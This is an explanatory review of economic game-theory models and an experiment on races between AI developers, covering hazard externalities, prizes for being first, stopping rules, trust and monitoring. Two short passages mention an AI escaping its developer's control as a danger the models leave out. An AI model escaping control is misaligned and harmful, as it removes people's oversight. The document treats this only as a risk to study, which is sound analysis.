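In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they are. A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has an even chance of winning, and cutting safety makes that win worth less. If a team knows it is weak, it will probably lose if it is careful, so it has little to lose by cutting safety. When both teams know both capabilities, close races are the dangerous ones, because a slight cut in safety could decide the winner.

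The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* overstates this result when it claims that danger increases the more the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. In the first row of the table, teams that know each other's capabilities as well as their own are safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues mention this exception in the body of the paper.

Luck also changes the result. In the original model the team with the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues let a weaker team win sometimes. They use the term "decisiveness" for how reliably a small lead wins. At a decisiveness of 6, a team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 77% of the time. In their main numerical example, letting teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own makes the race more dangerous when decisiveness is above about 6 and safer when it is below. If luck matters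 a lot, a team gains little by cutting corners even in a close race, and a team that learns it is far behind may stop trying to catch up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War cases. When the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was narrowly behind and sped up its own programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced against it. These cases fit the theory but are a weak test of it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

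AI companies publish scores on the same tests and can try each other's products, so they know a good deal about their rivals' released models but less about unreleased ones. The industry is therefore somewhere between the second and third columns of the table, and it isn't obvious that more openness about capabilities would make it safer.

### Three developers and a shared risk

Armstrong and colleagues model how careful the winner is, but not how long development takes. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models speed directly in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper covers the period between two future milestones, when AI can do all the work of a machine-learning engineer and when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

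In one model, three equal developers at full speed put 50% of their computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. They get from the first milestone to the second in 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months and better AI models speed up research, so the first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half only 3.

Gan describes the danger as a hazard, the monthly chance of a catastrophe given that none has yet occurred. A hazard of 1% a month gives a probability of about 11% over a year. Some of the risk comes from having a dangerous model in use, and it accumulates every month. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accumulates with every advance. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it at the full-speed rate reduces all later hazards to 36% of what they would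 have been.

Delay therefore means that developers spend more months with dangerous models but know more about safety when they reach each new level of capability. In Gan's main scenario, the safety benefit outweighs the added risk over the range that matters, and the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%.

In Gan's model, three developers compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all of them are level. A catastrophe at any developer destroys all three businesses, so a developer that speeds up endangers its rivals as well as itself. Each developer considers only the danger to its own business, and Gan calls the danger to the others the hazard externality.

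Suppose one developer considers waiting another month. It loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and about 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75%. If all three developers waited a month, the total hazard would fall by *V*. If one waits alone, the hazard falls by only *V*/3. The other two also benefit, but the developer that waits doesn't count their benefit. It therefore waits only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, which means *V* must be at least 8.25%.

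If a common rule makes all three wait, nobody's chance of winning the prize changes. Each developer then loses only 0.25% from the month's delay, and gains from waiting whenever *V* is above 0.25%. Developers in the race demand 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as they would if they decided together.

The table shows the results of Gan's main scenario. The common rule is the single research share that would give the developers the highest total payoff. Gan reports all of the figures except the 37 months, which follow from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

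| | Computing power spent on capability research | Time between milestones | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without a prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

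Most of the improvement takes years. If the developers can agree to delay by only one year, the probability of catastrophe is still 47%.

The common rule leaves only 0.06% of the developers' computing power for research, but their computing power keeps doubling in the model. After 69 months it has grown about 2,900-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than the developers' entire computing power at the start. This growth probably would not continue under the rule. Investors pay for data centres largely because they expect better models soon, and they would have to wait almost six years.

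### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Gan removes the prize and the hazard externality one at a time to measure how much each contributes to the probability of catastrophe, which is 75% in the race and 5.8% under the common rule. Removing the prize first lowers the probability to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the prize then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap.

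Both calculations are correct. The prize and the externality multiply each other's effects, because a developer that gets only a third of the benefit of waiting needs that benefit to be three times as large to justify waiting. With either one alone, developers would be fairly slow. Gan averages the two orders and gets 65%, but averaging is only a convention when two causes interact this way.

The prize for being first explains less when the danger is smaller. Gan repeats the exercise assuming a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, which the common rule would reduce to 3.8%.

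| Share of the gap due to the prize | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Prize removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Prize removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

With less danger to avoid, a month's delay is worth less, and the developers would hurry more even without a prize.

Gan also varies the size of the prize alone, and in the model a smaller prize slows development a great deal. When the prize falls from half of the industry's final value to a quarter, the developers cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to about 8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49%. When the prize rises to three quarters, they put 95% into capability research, the most the model allows, and the probability rises to 81%.

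Requiring developers to do more safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule that also sets their speed. If each has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, they respond by spending the other 75% on capability research. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with 4.1% if the rule also set their speed. This is partly why Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety checks but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

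### More competitors

In Gan's model, the race is faster when there are more developers. With two, each puts 11% of its computing power into capability research, the race takes about 28 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. With three, each puts in 50%, the race takes 18 months, and the probability is 75%. With four, each puts in the maximum of 95%, the race takes less than 15 months, and the probability is 81%. When a developer has more rivals, it can take the prize from more of them, and it bears a smaller share of the danger it creates.

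Those figures assume that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer adds a fixed amount of danger instead, each may slow down as others join. Total risk still rises as the number of developers goes from one to five in every case Gan calculates.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they devote a larger share of it to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

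They also find that a firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical value. Above that value, firms keep racing although they expect a net loss even for the winner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe AGI is worth 8 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe means a loss of 10 for every firm, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The winner can expect 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 10 = −1. A firm that drops out while another builds AGI would still suffer any catastrophe and can expect −5, so it does better to stay in and try to win.

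This could explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions of dollars in it. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Bueno de Mesquita's suggestion that firms may support regulation because common limits would reduce the pressure on all of them. An executive who calls for rules while continuing to race may therefore be sincere, but may also want credit for caution without slowing down, and nothing in the model distinguishes these motives.

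Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, the extra resources can reduce the risk, since each firm can do more safety research alongside its other work. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry. The frontier AI industry is quite concentrated, but nobody knows whether it has few enough firms for this to happen.

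In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually raises the probability of disaster but sometimes lowers it. If the teams know each other's capabilities, with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the probability is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If each team knows only its own capability, with μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the probability falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

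*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a patent race in which each firm pays upfront for a chance of making a discovery at some random date, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. When a firm has more rivals, it invests less because it is less likely to win, but the first discovery still comes sooner because more firms are trying. For example, two firms that each have a 10% chance a year will take about five years on average to produce a discovery, while four firms that each have an 8% chance will take about three.

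Loury also found that, for a given number of firms, each firm invests more than would be best for society. When one firm wins, the others lose their chance of the prize, and firms don't count that loss when deciding how much to invest. The prize in Gan's model works the same way. But a patent race carries no risk of catastrophe, so excess investment wastes money rather than creating danger.

In *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, Sah and Stiglitz describe a case in which the number of firms has no effect on total research. Suppose that a firm profits from a discovery only if no other firm makes it too, since competition would otherwise drive prices down to cost. An extra research project then brings in more money only if it succeeds and all the other projects fail, whoever owns them. Firms add projects until the next one isn't worth its cost, so the total is the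 same whether there are two firms or ten.

More competition can also weaken the incentive to innovate. Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom, Richard Blundell and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied British listed companies from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how low profit margins were, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Their explanation is that firms that are level with each other innovate to escape competition. A firm that is behind may not try to catch up if competition is so fierce that it would earn little even after doing so. Aamir Hashmi (2013) repeated the analysis for American manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship instead, so the pattern may not be general.

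The leading AI developers are evenly matched enough that the first effect probably dominates, so more competition would make them hurry. In China's crowded market for humanoid robots, however, the reasoning of Aghion and colleagues implies that some firms would try less hard if they considered only future profits and not their next round of funding.

### One developer's restraint

A developer that slows down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of the three developers in Gan's model cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

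The rivals slow down a little because each is now more likely to win, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain from moving even faster. If the prize were smaller than in Gan's main scenario, the rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about restraint. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The commitment would have to be binding, and rivals would have to be able to check it, because the firm would be tempted to speed up again once they had slowed down.

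They also suggest that a government could enter the race with a project that puts safety first. The project would reduce risk if it won, and could encourage the private firms to be more careful even if it lost.

### Sharing every finding

Gan considers what would happen if every developer published its capability findings immediately. All developers would have the same knowledge, so none could win the prize by moving faster. Each developer's research would also advance them all equally. A developer deciding whether to speed up would then weigh the whole danger against the whole benefit of arriving sooner, which is the same trade-off used to set a common rule. The developers would voluntarily slow down to the pace set by that rule.

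This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result, although their formula gives a safety level of zero if two teams share everything and become equally capable, making the lead *D* zero. Equal teams in their model can still get ahead by cutting safety, but Gan's developers can't get ahead at all, because anything one of them discovers goes straight to the others. Sharing every discovery would therefore end a race, even though telling rivals only how far you have got could make it more dangerous.

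Full sharing goes much further than what companies now call open source. A developer that publishes a model six months after training it has had a six-month lead. It can also keep some of its research secret, or publish a finished model without explaining how it was made. Gan also notes that published findings would reach foreign rivals, which the theoretical model leaves out. They could reach people who want to use AI to do harm, too.

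### Letting a rival go first

Being first also has disadvantages. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between releasing an AI system now and testing it before a possible later release. Going first wins a firm a larger share of the market, but a firm that waits can see whether its rival's system causes harm and learn something about its own, because AI systems resemble each other.

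Competition can therefore lead firms to release too early or to wait too long. If going first brings a large advantage, both firms may release their systems too early. If testing is unreliable and the two systems are very similar, each may wait for the other to take the risk, even when both would earn more by releasing now. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the firms move from releasing too early to waiting too long. At very high risk both hold back, as they would if they decided together.

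Fear that a rival will rush can start a race even if neither the prize nor the danger changes. In part of the model there are two equilibria. Both firms wait if each expects the other to wait, and both rush if each expects the other to rush.

Choi and colleagues add the benefit to consumers and the firm's legal liability for harm, which Gan leaves out. They find that a single firm will release its system at the right time for society if it ignores the same share of the harm as of the benefit. If consumers gain three times as much as the firm earns in profit, the firm receives a quarter of the total benefit, so it should pay for a quarter of any harm. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would wait too long. Two competing firms might still release their systems too early under such a rule.

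This model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it would not hold for an AI that had escaped its developer's control.

### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% risk and the three developers from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by a group that forecasts AI progress. The group says it is "highly uncertain" and gives these figures "for the sake of example". Gan also presents them as a scenario, not as estimates.

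Gan also derived the strength of the contest for the prize from an assumption rather than measuring it. Gan assumed that racing developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research, then calculated how much an early arrival must improve a developer's chances for this to be an equilibrium. This method attributes to the prize any speed that the rest of the model doesn't explain. It fails if the period between the milestones is shorter than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 12%, because no strength of contest then produces the assumed 50%.

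Developers would race just as fast with no prize at all if they valued each month of earlier arrival at 2.75% of their payoff instead of 0.25%, since 3 × 2.75% is again 8.25%. They might value it that highly if they believed that people die because of delay. But they would then choose a different common rule, spending 3.1% on capability research and taking about 37 months, with a 33% risk of catastrophe. Agreement among developers would make less difference if they were hurrying for the benefits rather than to win.

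Gan's model leaves revenue from customers out of the developers' payoff, so a company loses nothing by taking computing power away from customers. Including that revenue might slow the race, because computers that serve customers can't train new models. It might also make the race faster, because customers tend to move to whoever has the best model. Developers in Gan's model also choose one speed and keep it throughout, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can pause or speed up at any time.

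Gan's case for delay depends on the assumption that safety research makes steady progress while capability research slows down. If safety knowledge does not accumulate, slowing down only lengthens the time people are exposed to dangerous models. Gan finds that developers would then not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

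## Models of when competing firms stop

Unlike Gan's developers, real firms can watch each other and change course, so one firm's restraint may lead another to hold back too. The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University studied this in two papers in 2026. The firms in their models care only about profit, but a disaster would end everyone's profits. Each firm therefore has a reason to avoid one, and that is sometimes enough to stop a race.

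### The stopping rule

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms, each of which improves its technology at a fixed speed until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could reduce both firms' profits to zero forever. The risk depends only on the frontier, which is the technology level of the more advanced firm. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning money from what they have built.

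Suppose that the rival has stopped. If the other firm develops for a little longer, it raises all its later profits by some proportion, but also puts all of them at risk. It should stop as soon as

∂ log *π* / ∂*t* ≤ *λ*,

where *π* is its yearly profit, *t* is its own level of technology and *λ* is the hazard. The left side is the proportional profit gain from scaling, which means developing the technology further. If profit would grow at a rate of 0.3 a year, the firm continues at a hazard of 0.2 a year and stops at a hazard of 0.4. The discount rate doesn't appear in the rule, because the gain and the risk apply to the same future profits. An impatient firm therefore stops at the same point as a patient one.

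Because the gain is measured in proportion to current profit, a firm that already earns a lot has less reason to continue. In one of the paper's examples, better technology reduces costs, and both firms stop immediately if the market is nearly twice as large. The rule doesn't strictly apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, since the model requires positive profits and both companies had operating losses in the third quarter of 2026. But a company that earns little now and expects to earn a lot later stands to make a very large proportional gain, so it would continue at a hazard that would stop an established business. The model also leaves out the cost of development. A company that could become profitable by ending its training runs would have an extra reason to stop.

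The size of the gain from a better model is disputed. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman compares AI models to cars that reach 300, 400 and then 500 miles an hour. Racing drivers care about the difference, but most people don't, so the very best model may matter to fewer and fewer users, which would reduce the gain from scaling. Furman also points out that customers can switch fairly easily between ChatGPT and Claude. This makes it less likely that one company will dominate, but it could also increase the gain from scaling, because a firm with a slightly better model could quickly take its rival's customers.

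### How far the frontier goes

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier never passes the level at which two evenly matched firms would stop under the rule. Fudenberg and Koh prove this by reasoning backwards. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see it stop. The rival will then face a competitor whose technology will never improve again, and under the rule it will stop too. Continuing would be worse for either firm, so both stop there if they have not stopped already.

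There is also a lower bound, the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point. Fudenberg and Koh call this firm a monopolist. They assume that a rival's progress never reduces a firm's own proportional gain from scaling, so the last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist.

One of their examples is a contest for customers. As a firm's technology improves, the market it can serve grows at a rate of 0.3 a year. When the firms are level, each can add another 0.5 a year by taking customers from the other. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 a year. The upper bound is where the hazard reaches 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, after about 3.5 years. The table adds the probability of a disaster by each stopping point, calculated from the hazard.

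| | Years of development | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Best common stopping point for the two firms | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower bound (monopolist) | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper bound | 3.5 | 78% |

If the two firms chose a stopping point together, they would ignore the 0.5, because each firm's gain from taking customers is the other's loss. They would still want the profits from better technology, but they would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, after one year. Competition for customers can therefore more than triple the length of the race and raise the probability of a disaster from 22% to as much as 78%, even though the firms in this example are rational and can see each other perfectly.

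While the hazard is low, each firm wants to continue regardless of what its rival does. Once the hazard is high enough, each wants to stop, but only if the other does too. This is a coordination problem, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* criticizes public debate for assuming a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of the heads of two AI companies, who said at Davos in January 2026 that they would prefer a slowdown if everyone joined it.

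### Slow detection

Now suppose a firm stops but its rival takes some time to find out. Meanwhile the rival keeps advancing, so the firm that stopped loses profit and still faces the hazard. If the delay is long enough, stopping first isn't worth it. Racing forever then becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is eventually certain.

The paper illustrates this with a constant hazard of 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 a year, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.1. The hazard exceeds the gain from scaling, so the firms would both stop at once if they could see each other. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if the average delay is longer than

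(1 − 0.5 + 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 15 years.

If the hazard were 0.6, the limit would be 7 years. Customers would probably notice much sooner if a company's models had stopped improving. Two firms that are sure of each other's good sense can therefore tolerate a lot of secrecy in this example, though less if the hazard is lower.

With a shorter delay, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, because the firm that holds out gains a small lead before it learns that the other has stopped. Economists call this a war of attrition. It pushes the frontier past the upper bound, but if detection is fast enough, holding out gains little and the average excess is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

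### Three zones of trust

A firm might also suspect that its rival will never stop, even when stopping would be more profitable. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival a "crazy type". They measure trust, which they call "perceived rationality" in the August version of the paper, by how likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational. They find three zones, whose boundaries depend on the hazard, the profits and the speed of detection.

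With the numbers above and an average delay of two years, a firm is in the low zone if it gives its rival less than a 9% chance of being rational. Every equilibrium in this zone is a race that ends in disaster. Between 9% and 17%, there are equilibria in which both firms stop at once and others in which both race forever. Above 17%, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems too likely to hold out. Two rational firms might still race forever, but if each gives the other a 50% chance of being rational, the probability of that is at most about 4%.

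These thresholds are low because both firms do far better if both stop. Each then keeps a business worth ten years of current profit, compared with only about 1.2 years of expected discounted profit before the disaster if both race. Even a small chance that the rival will stop can therefore justify the risk of stopping alone. The firms need more trust when the technology is less dangerous. With an average delay of one year, the low zone ends at 11% if the hazard is 1 and at 25% if the hazard is 0.6.

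Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose to argue that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk each believe the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. Fearing what a rival would do after winning is different from doubting that it would ever stop, but it could have the same effect. An executive who thinks the world will be safer if their own company wins may keep going when profit alone would favour stopping, and competitors who know this have good reason to treat the company as one that never stops.

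### Why faster detection can hurt and then help

Two competing firms can both stop at an agreed time, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Faster detection makes it harder to stop by agreement and easier for one firm to stop first.

When two firms have agreed to stop at a set time, a firm that doubts its rival is tempted to continue until it has proof that the rival has stopped. If proof would take years, continuing that long is dangerous, so the firm may as well keep the agreement. If it would take only months, continuing adds little danger, but both firms reason this way, so neither stops and the proof never comes. A firm that stops first, by contrast, wants its rival to find out as soon as possible, because a rational rival will then stop too.

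The table applies the paper's formulas to a firm that believes there is an 8% chance its rival is rational. Each figure is the value of a choice, measured in years of current profit. The first two columns assume that a rational rival stops at the agreed time, and the third assumes that it stops only after learning that the first firm has stopped.

| Average delay | Stop at the agreed time | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
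|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4 years** | 1.48 | 1.41 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| **1 year** | 1.48 | 1.63 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| **3 months** | 1.48 | 1.80 | 1.29 | 1.18 |

With a delay of four years, a firm does better to keep the agreement than to wait for proof, so both firms can stop together. With a delay of one year, a firm does better to wait, so the agreement fails. Because stopping first is still worth less than racing, the firms then race until disaster. With a delay of three months, stopping first is better than racing. In this example, the firms are certain to race if the average delay is between about six months and two and a half years.

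Even with the three-month delay, the paper's formula allows up to a 60% chance that two rational firms will race forever. The harmful effect also depends on very low trust. If each firm gives the other a 50% chance of being rational, the example stays in the high zone at every delay of four years or less, and faster detection only ever lowers the maximum chance of an endless race. Better monitoring is therefore most likely to backfire when each firm thinks the other is very unlikely to be rational, and then only if detection is still too slow to make stopping first worthwhile.

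### A moving safety threshold

The two economists' *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, released in September, allows firms to slow down, pause and start again. At each moment a firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold marks the highest capability that is safe given the current state of safety research or of society's preparations. It rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

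Both firms face a hazard only while the frontier is above the threshold, and the hazard may grow as the frontier moves further above it. Unlike stopping in *Racing to Ruin*, pausing doesn't end the hazard immediately, because models that are already too capable remain dangerous until safety catches up.

The paper compares two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm develops at full speed in every situation. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level race up to the threshold if they are below it, and then move along it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up with them. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting would cost too much. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader pauses or slows down to let it catch up if that is more profitable than keeping the lead.

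For example, suppose that two level firms start exactly on the threshold, that their profits grow at a rate of 0.2 a year when both race, and that the discount rate is 0.25. The threshold moves at half of full speed, so *g* is 0.5 and profits grow at 0.1 a year when both firms pace. For each firm, joint pacing is worth

1 / (0.25 − 0.1) = 6.67 years of current profit.

If both firms race, they face a constant hazard *λ*, and the race is worth 1 / (0.25 − 0.2 + *λ*) years of profit, which is 10 years at a hazard of 0.05 and 5 years at 0.15. The firms are better off pacing together if the hazard is above 0.1.

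### Three regions of risk

This calculation compares only joint payoffs. Pacing could make both firms better off and still fail if each expected the other to race. The conditions for an equilibrium depend on how much a firm's own progress raises its profit (*α*) and how much its rival's progress lowers it (*β*). In the example, *α* − *β* is 0.2.

When both firms pace, each gives up growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) a year and avoids the hazard. A leader that slows to the threshold's speed while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because the rival still takes profit from it. When the hazard is constant, these two amounts are the boundaries between the paper's regions. If *α* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.2, the boundaries are 0.1 and 0.2.

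| Hazard | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 6.67 | 10 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| **0.15** | 6.67 | 5 | Both racing and pacing |
| **0.25** | 6.67 | 3.33 | Pacing, but not racing in every situation |

In the middle region, two firms can be stuck in a race that both regret. Neither can end it by slowing down alone, because a rival that always races would pull ahead. Firms that are already pacing can keep each other pacing if each threatens to race forever should the other ever speed up.

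The boundaries also depend on how strongly the firms compete. If *α* were 0.25 and *β* were 0.05, the values of joint pacing and joint racing would not change, but the upper boundary would fall to 0.125. At a hazard of 0.15, racing in every situation would then no longer be an equilibrium.

Faster safety research reduces what firms give up by pacing, because it lets them move faster while they pace. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries fall to 0.04 and 0.08, and pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.05. However, the firms can't fund faster safety research, because *g* is set outside the model.

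Whether firms slow down also depends on where they start. If two level firms are already above the threshold and the hazard is 0.15, they will pause only if safety can catch up within about 15 months. If it would take longer, they prefer to race, even though they would have paced if they had started on the threshold. In this model, slowing down may no longer be in firms' interest if they wait too long.

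### Hidden internal models

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it. In the paper, a model earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it.

A firm that has agreed to pace can then race in secret for the length of the delay. With *g* at 0.5, a delay of one year lets it build a lead worth half a year of full-speed progress before its rival can react. The rival may then race too, but it can't close the gap because the first firm is also moving at full speed. A longer delay makes cheating more profitable.

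The delay firms can tolerate depends heavily on the hazard. With *α* at 0.4 and *β* at 0.2, pacing survives a delay of up to four years if the hazard is 0.15, but only about eight months if it is 0.11. Pacing fails even without a delay if the hazard is below 0.1, and survives any delay if it is at 0.2 or above. Hidden models therefore matter most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. The paper suggests that developers could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators report on their internal models.

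Greater visibility always helps in this model, partly because the firms never doubt each other's rationality. They are already cooperating, and visibility makes it harder to cheat. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms are waiting for evidence that a rival has stopped, and they are more tempted to wait when that evidence comes faster.

The assumption that a model is harmless until deployment is doubtful, because an AI that escaped its developer's control could do damage before any customer had used it. A firm that expected this would find secret racing less attractive, since it would bear the risk for months before earning any extra profit. But a firm that failed to notice the danger would race just as fast.

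### How well the models fit real firms

The firms in both models count only their own profits. At a hazard of 0.05, they prefer racing to pacing, although racing has a 39% chance of causing a disaster within ten years and pacing has none. If each firm also cared about the harm a disaster would do to other people, and valued it at 20 times its current yearly profit, the expected harm would reduce the value of racing from 10 to 6.67, the same as pacing. A disaster that killed many people would surely do much more harm than that. Firms may therefore race at a hazard that almost everyone else would find unacceptable.

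Some disasters would leave the developer in business. If an AI system helped a criminal attack a hospital, for example, the company that made it might lose little profit. Firms in both models have no reason to prevent such harm, so the self-interested restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe applies only to disasters large enough to ruin the industry.

Both papers also assume that firms know the hazard and agree about it. If both firms in the contest for customers believed the hazard was half its true size, they might continue for 5.2 years instead of 3.5, which would raise the probability of a disaster from 78% to 97%. If only one were too optimistic, it could advance the frontier by itself.

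Both papers analyse only two firms. Fudenberg and Koh argue that the upper bound in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for more than two, because each firm that stops knows the remaining firms will see this and reason the same way. Trusting that every competitor is rational becomes harder as the number of firms grows. If a developer has four competitors and gives each a 90% chance of being rational, the chance that all four are is 66%.

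American developers also compete with Chinese companies, which might continue if the American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from the American developers. A slowdown by the leaders would therefore slow their followers too. Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models includes this effect, since a firm's top speed doesn't depend on its rival's progress. In a model that did include it, a leader would lose less by slowing down.

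In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart. The August version defends this assumption because rebuilding teams and infrastructure may be too expensive. That might be true of a company that closed its research division, but a developer that paused training would still have its computers and most of its staff. In the July version, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can restart. The threat of a new race could persuade them to stop earlier, but it could also keep them racing past the upper bound.

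The July version also considers a hazard that continues after development stops. A firm then faces the existing danger whether it stops or not, so it considers only the danger it would add by continuing. It stops when the gain from scaling is no greater than the yearly increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. For example, if the gain is 0.3, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is 0.2, the firm stops only if the hazard is rising by at least 0.09 a year. If the hazard is 0.5, it has to be rising by at least 0.18 a year. A firm in great danger has less future profit to protect, so a higher level of risk can prolong the race.

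Fudenberg and Koh are still revising both papers. MIT's *Working Papers* lists a November version of *Racing to Ruin* and an October version of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

### Explaining a refusal to slow down

In these models, equally greedy firms may race or hold back, depending on the hazard, their trust in each other and what they can see. A company's refusal to slow down is therefore weak evidence that it is unusually greedy. Its managers might think a disaster is unlikely, that their rivals would continue anyway, or that nobody could check whether the others had slowed down.

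Each of these beliefs calls for different evidence. If two executives disagree about whether the hazard is 0.05 or 0.15 a year, one could want to race and the other to pace even though both are maximising profit. Better research on the dangers might bring them to agree. If they agree about the danger but doubt each other, a company's record of keeping costly promises is more relevant. If they can't see what each other is doing, they need a way to inspect each other's internal models and computing power. This evidence would not settle how much a company should care about harm to other people, which both models leave out.

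## Experiments and studies of people racing

Real people misjudge risks, copy each other and care about their standing, unlike the firms in these models, which calculate perfectly and want only profit. Most experiments and field studies find that people hurry or take more risks when they compete, but the size of the effect varies a lot, and almost none of the evidence comes from people who build AI.

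### A race between pairs of strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up online participants and asked each to play a company in a technological race. The results supported neither of their preregistered hypotheses: that people would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk would predict unsafe choices.

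In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which would be the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Each round also paid a few points.

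| Points for the player each round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all these points. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

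From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The difference is statistically significant, but Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after players had behaved differently from what the researchers originally predicted.

Fernández Domingos and Han also analysed a version of the game with four simple strategies. In equilibrium, everyone always chooses Unsafe at 60% and always chooses Safe at 90%. The real players behaved almost identically in the two groups, so the theory predicted their behaviour poorly.

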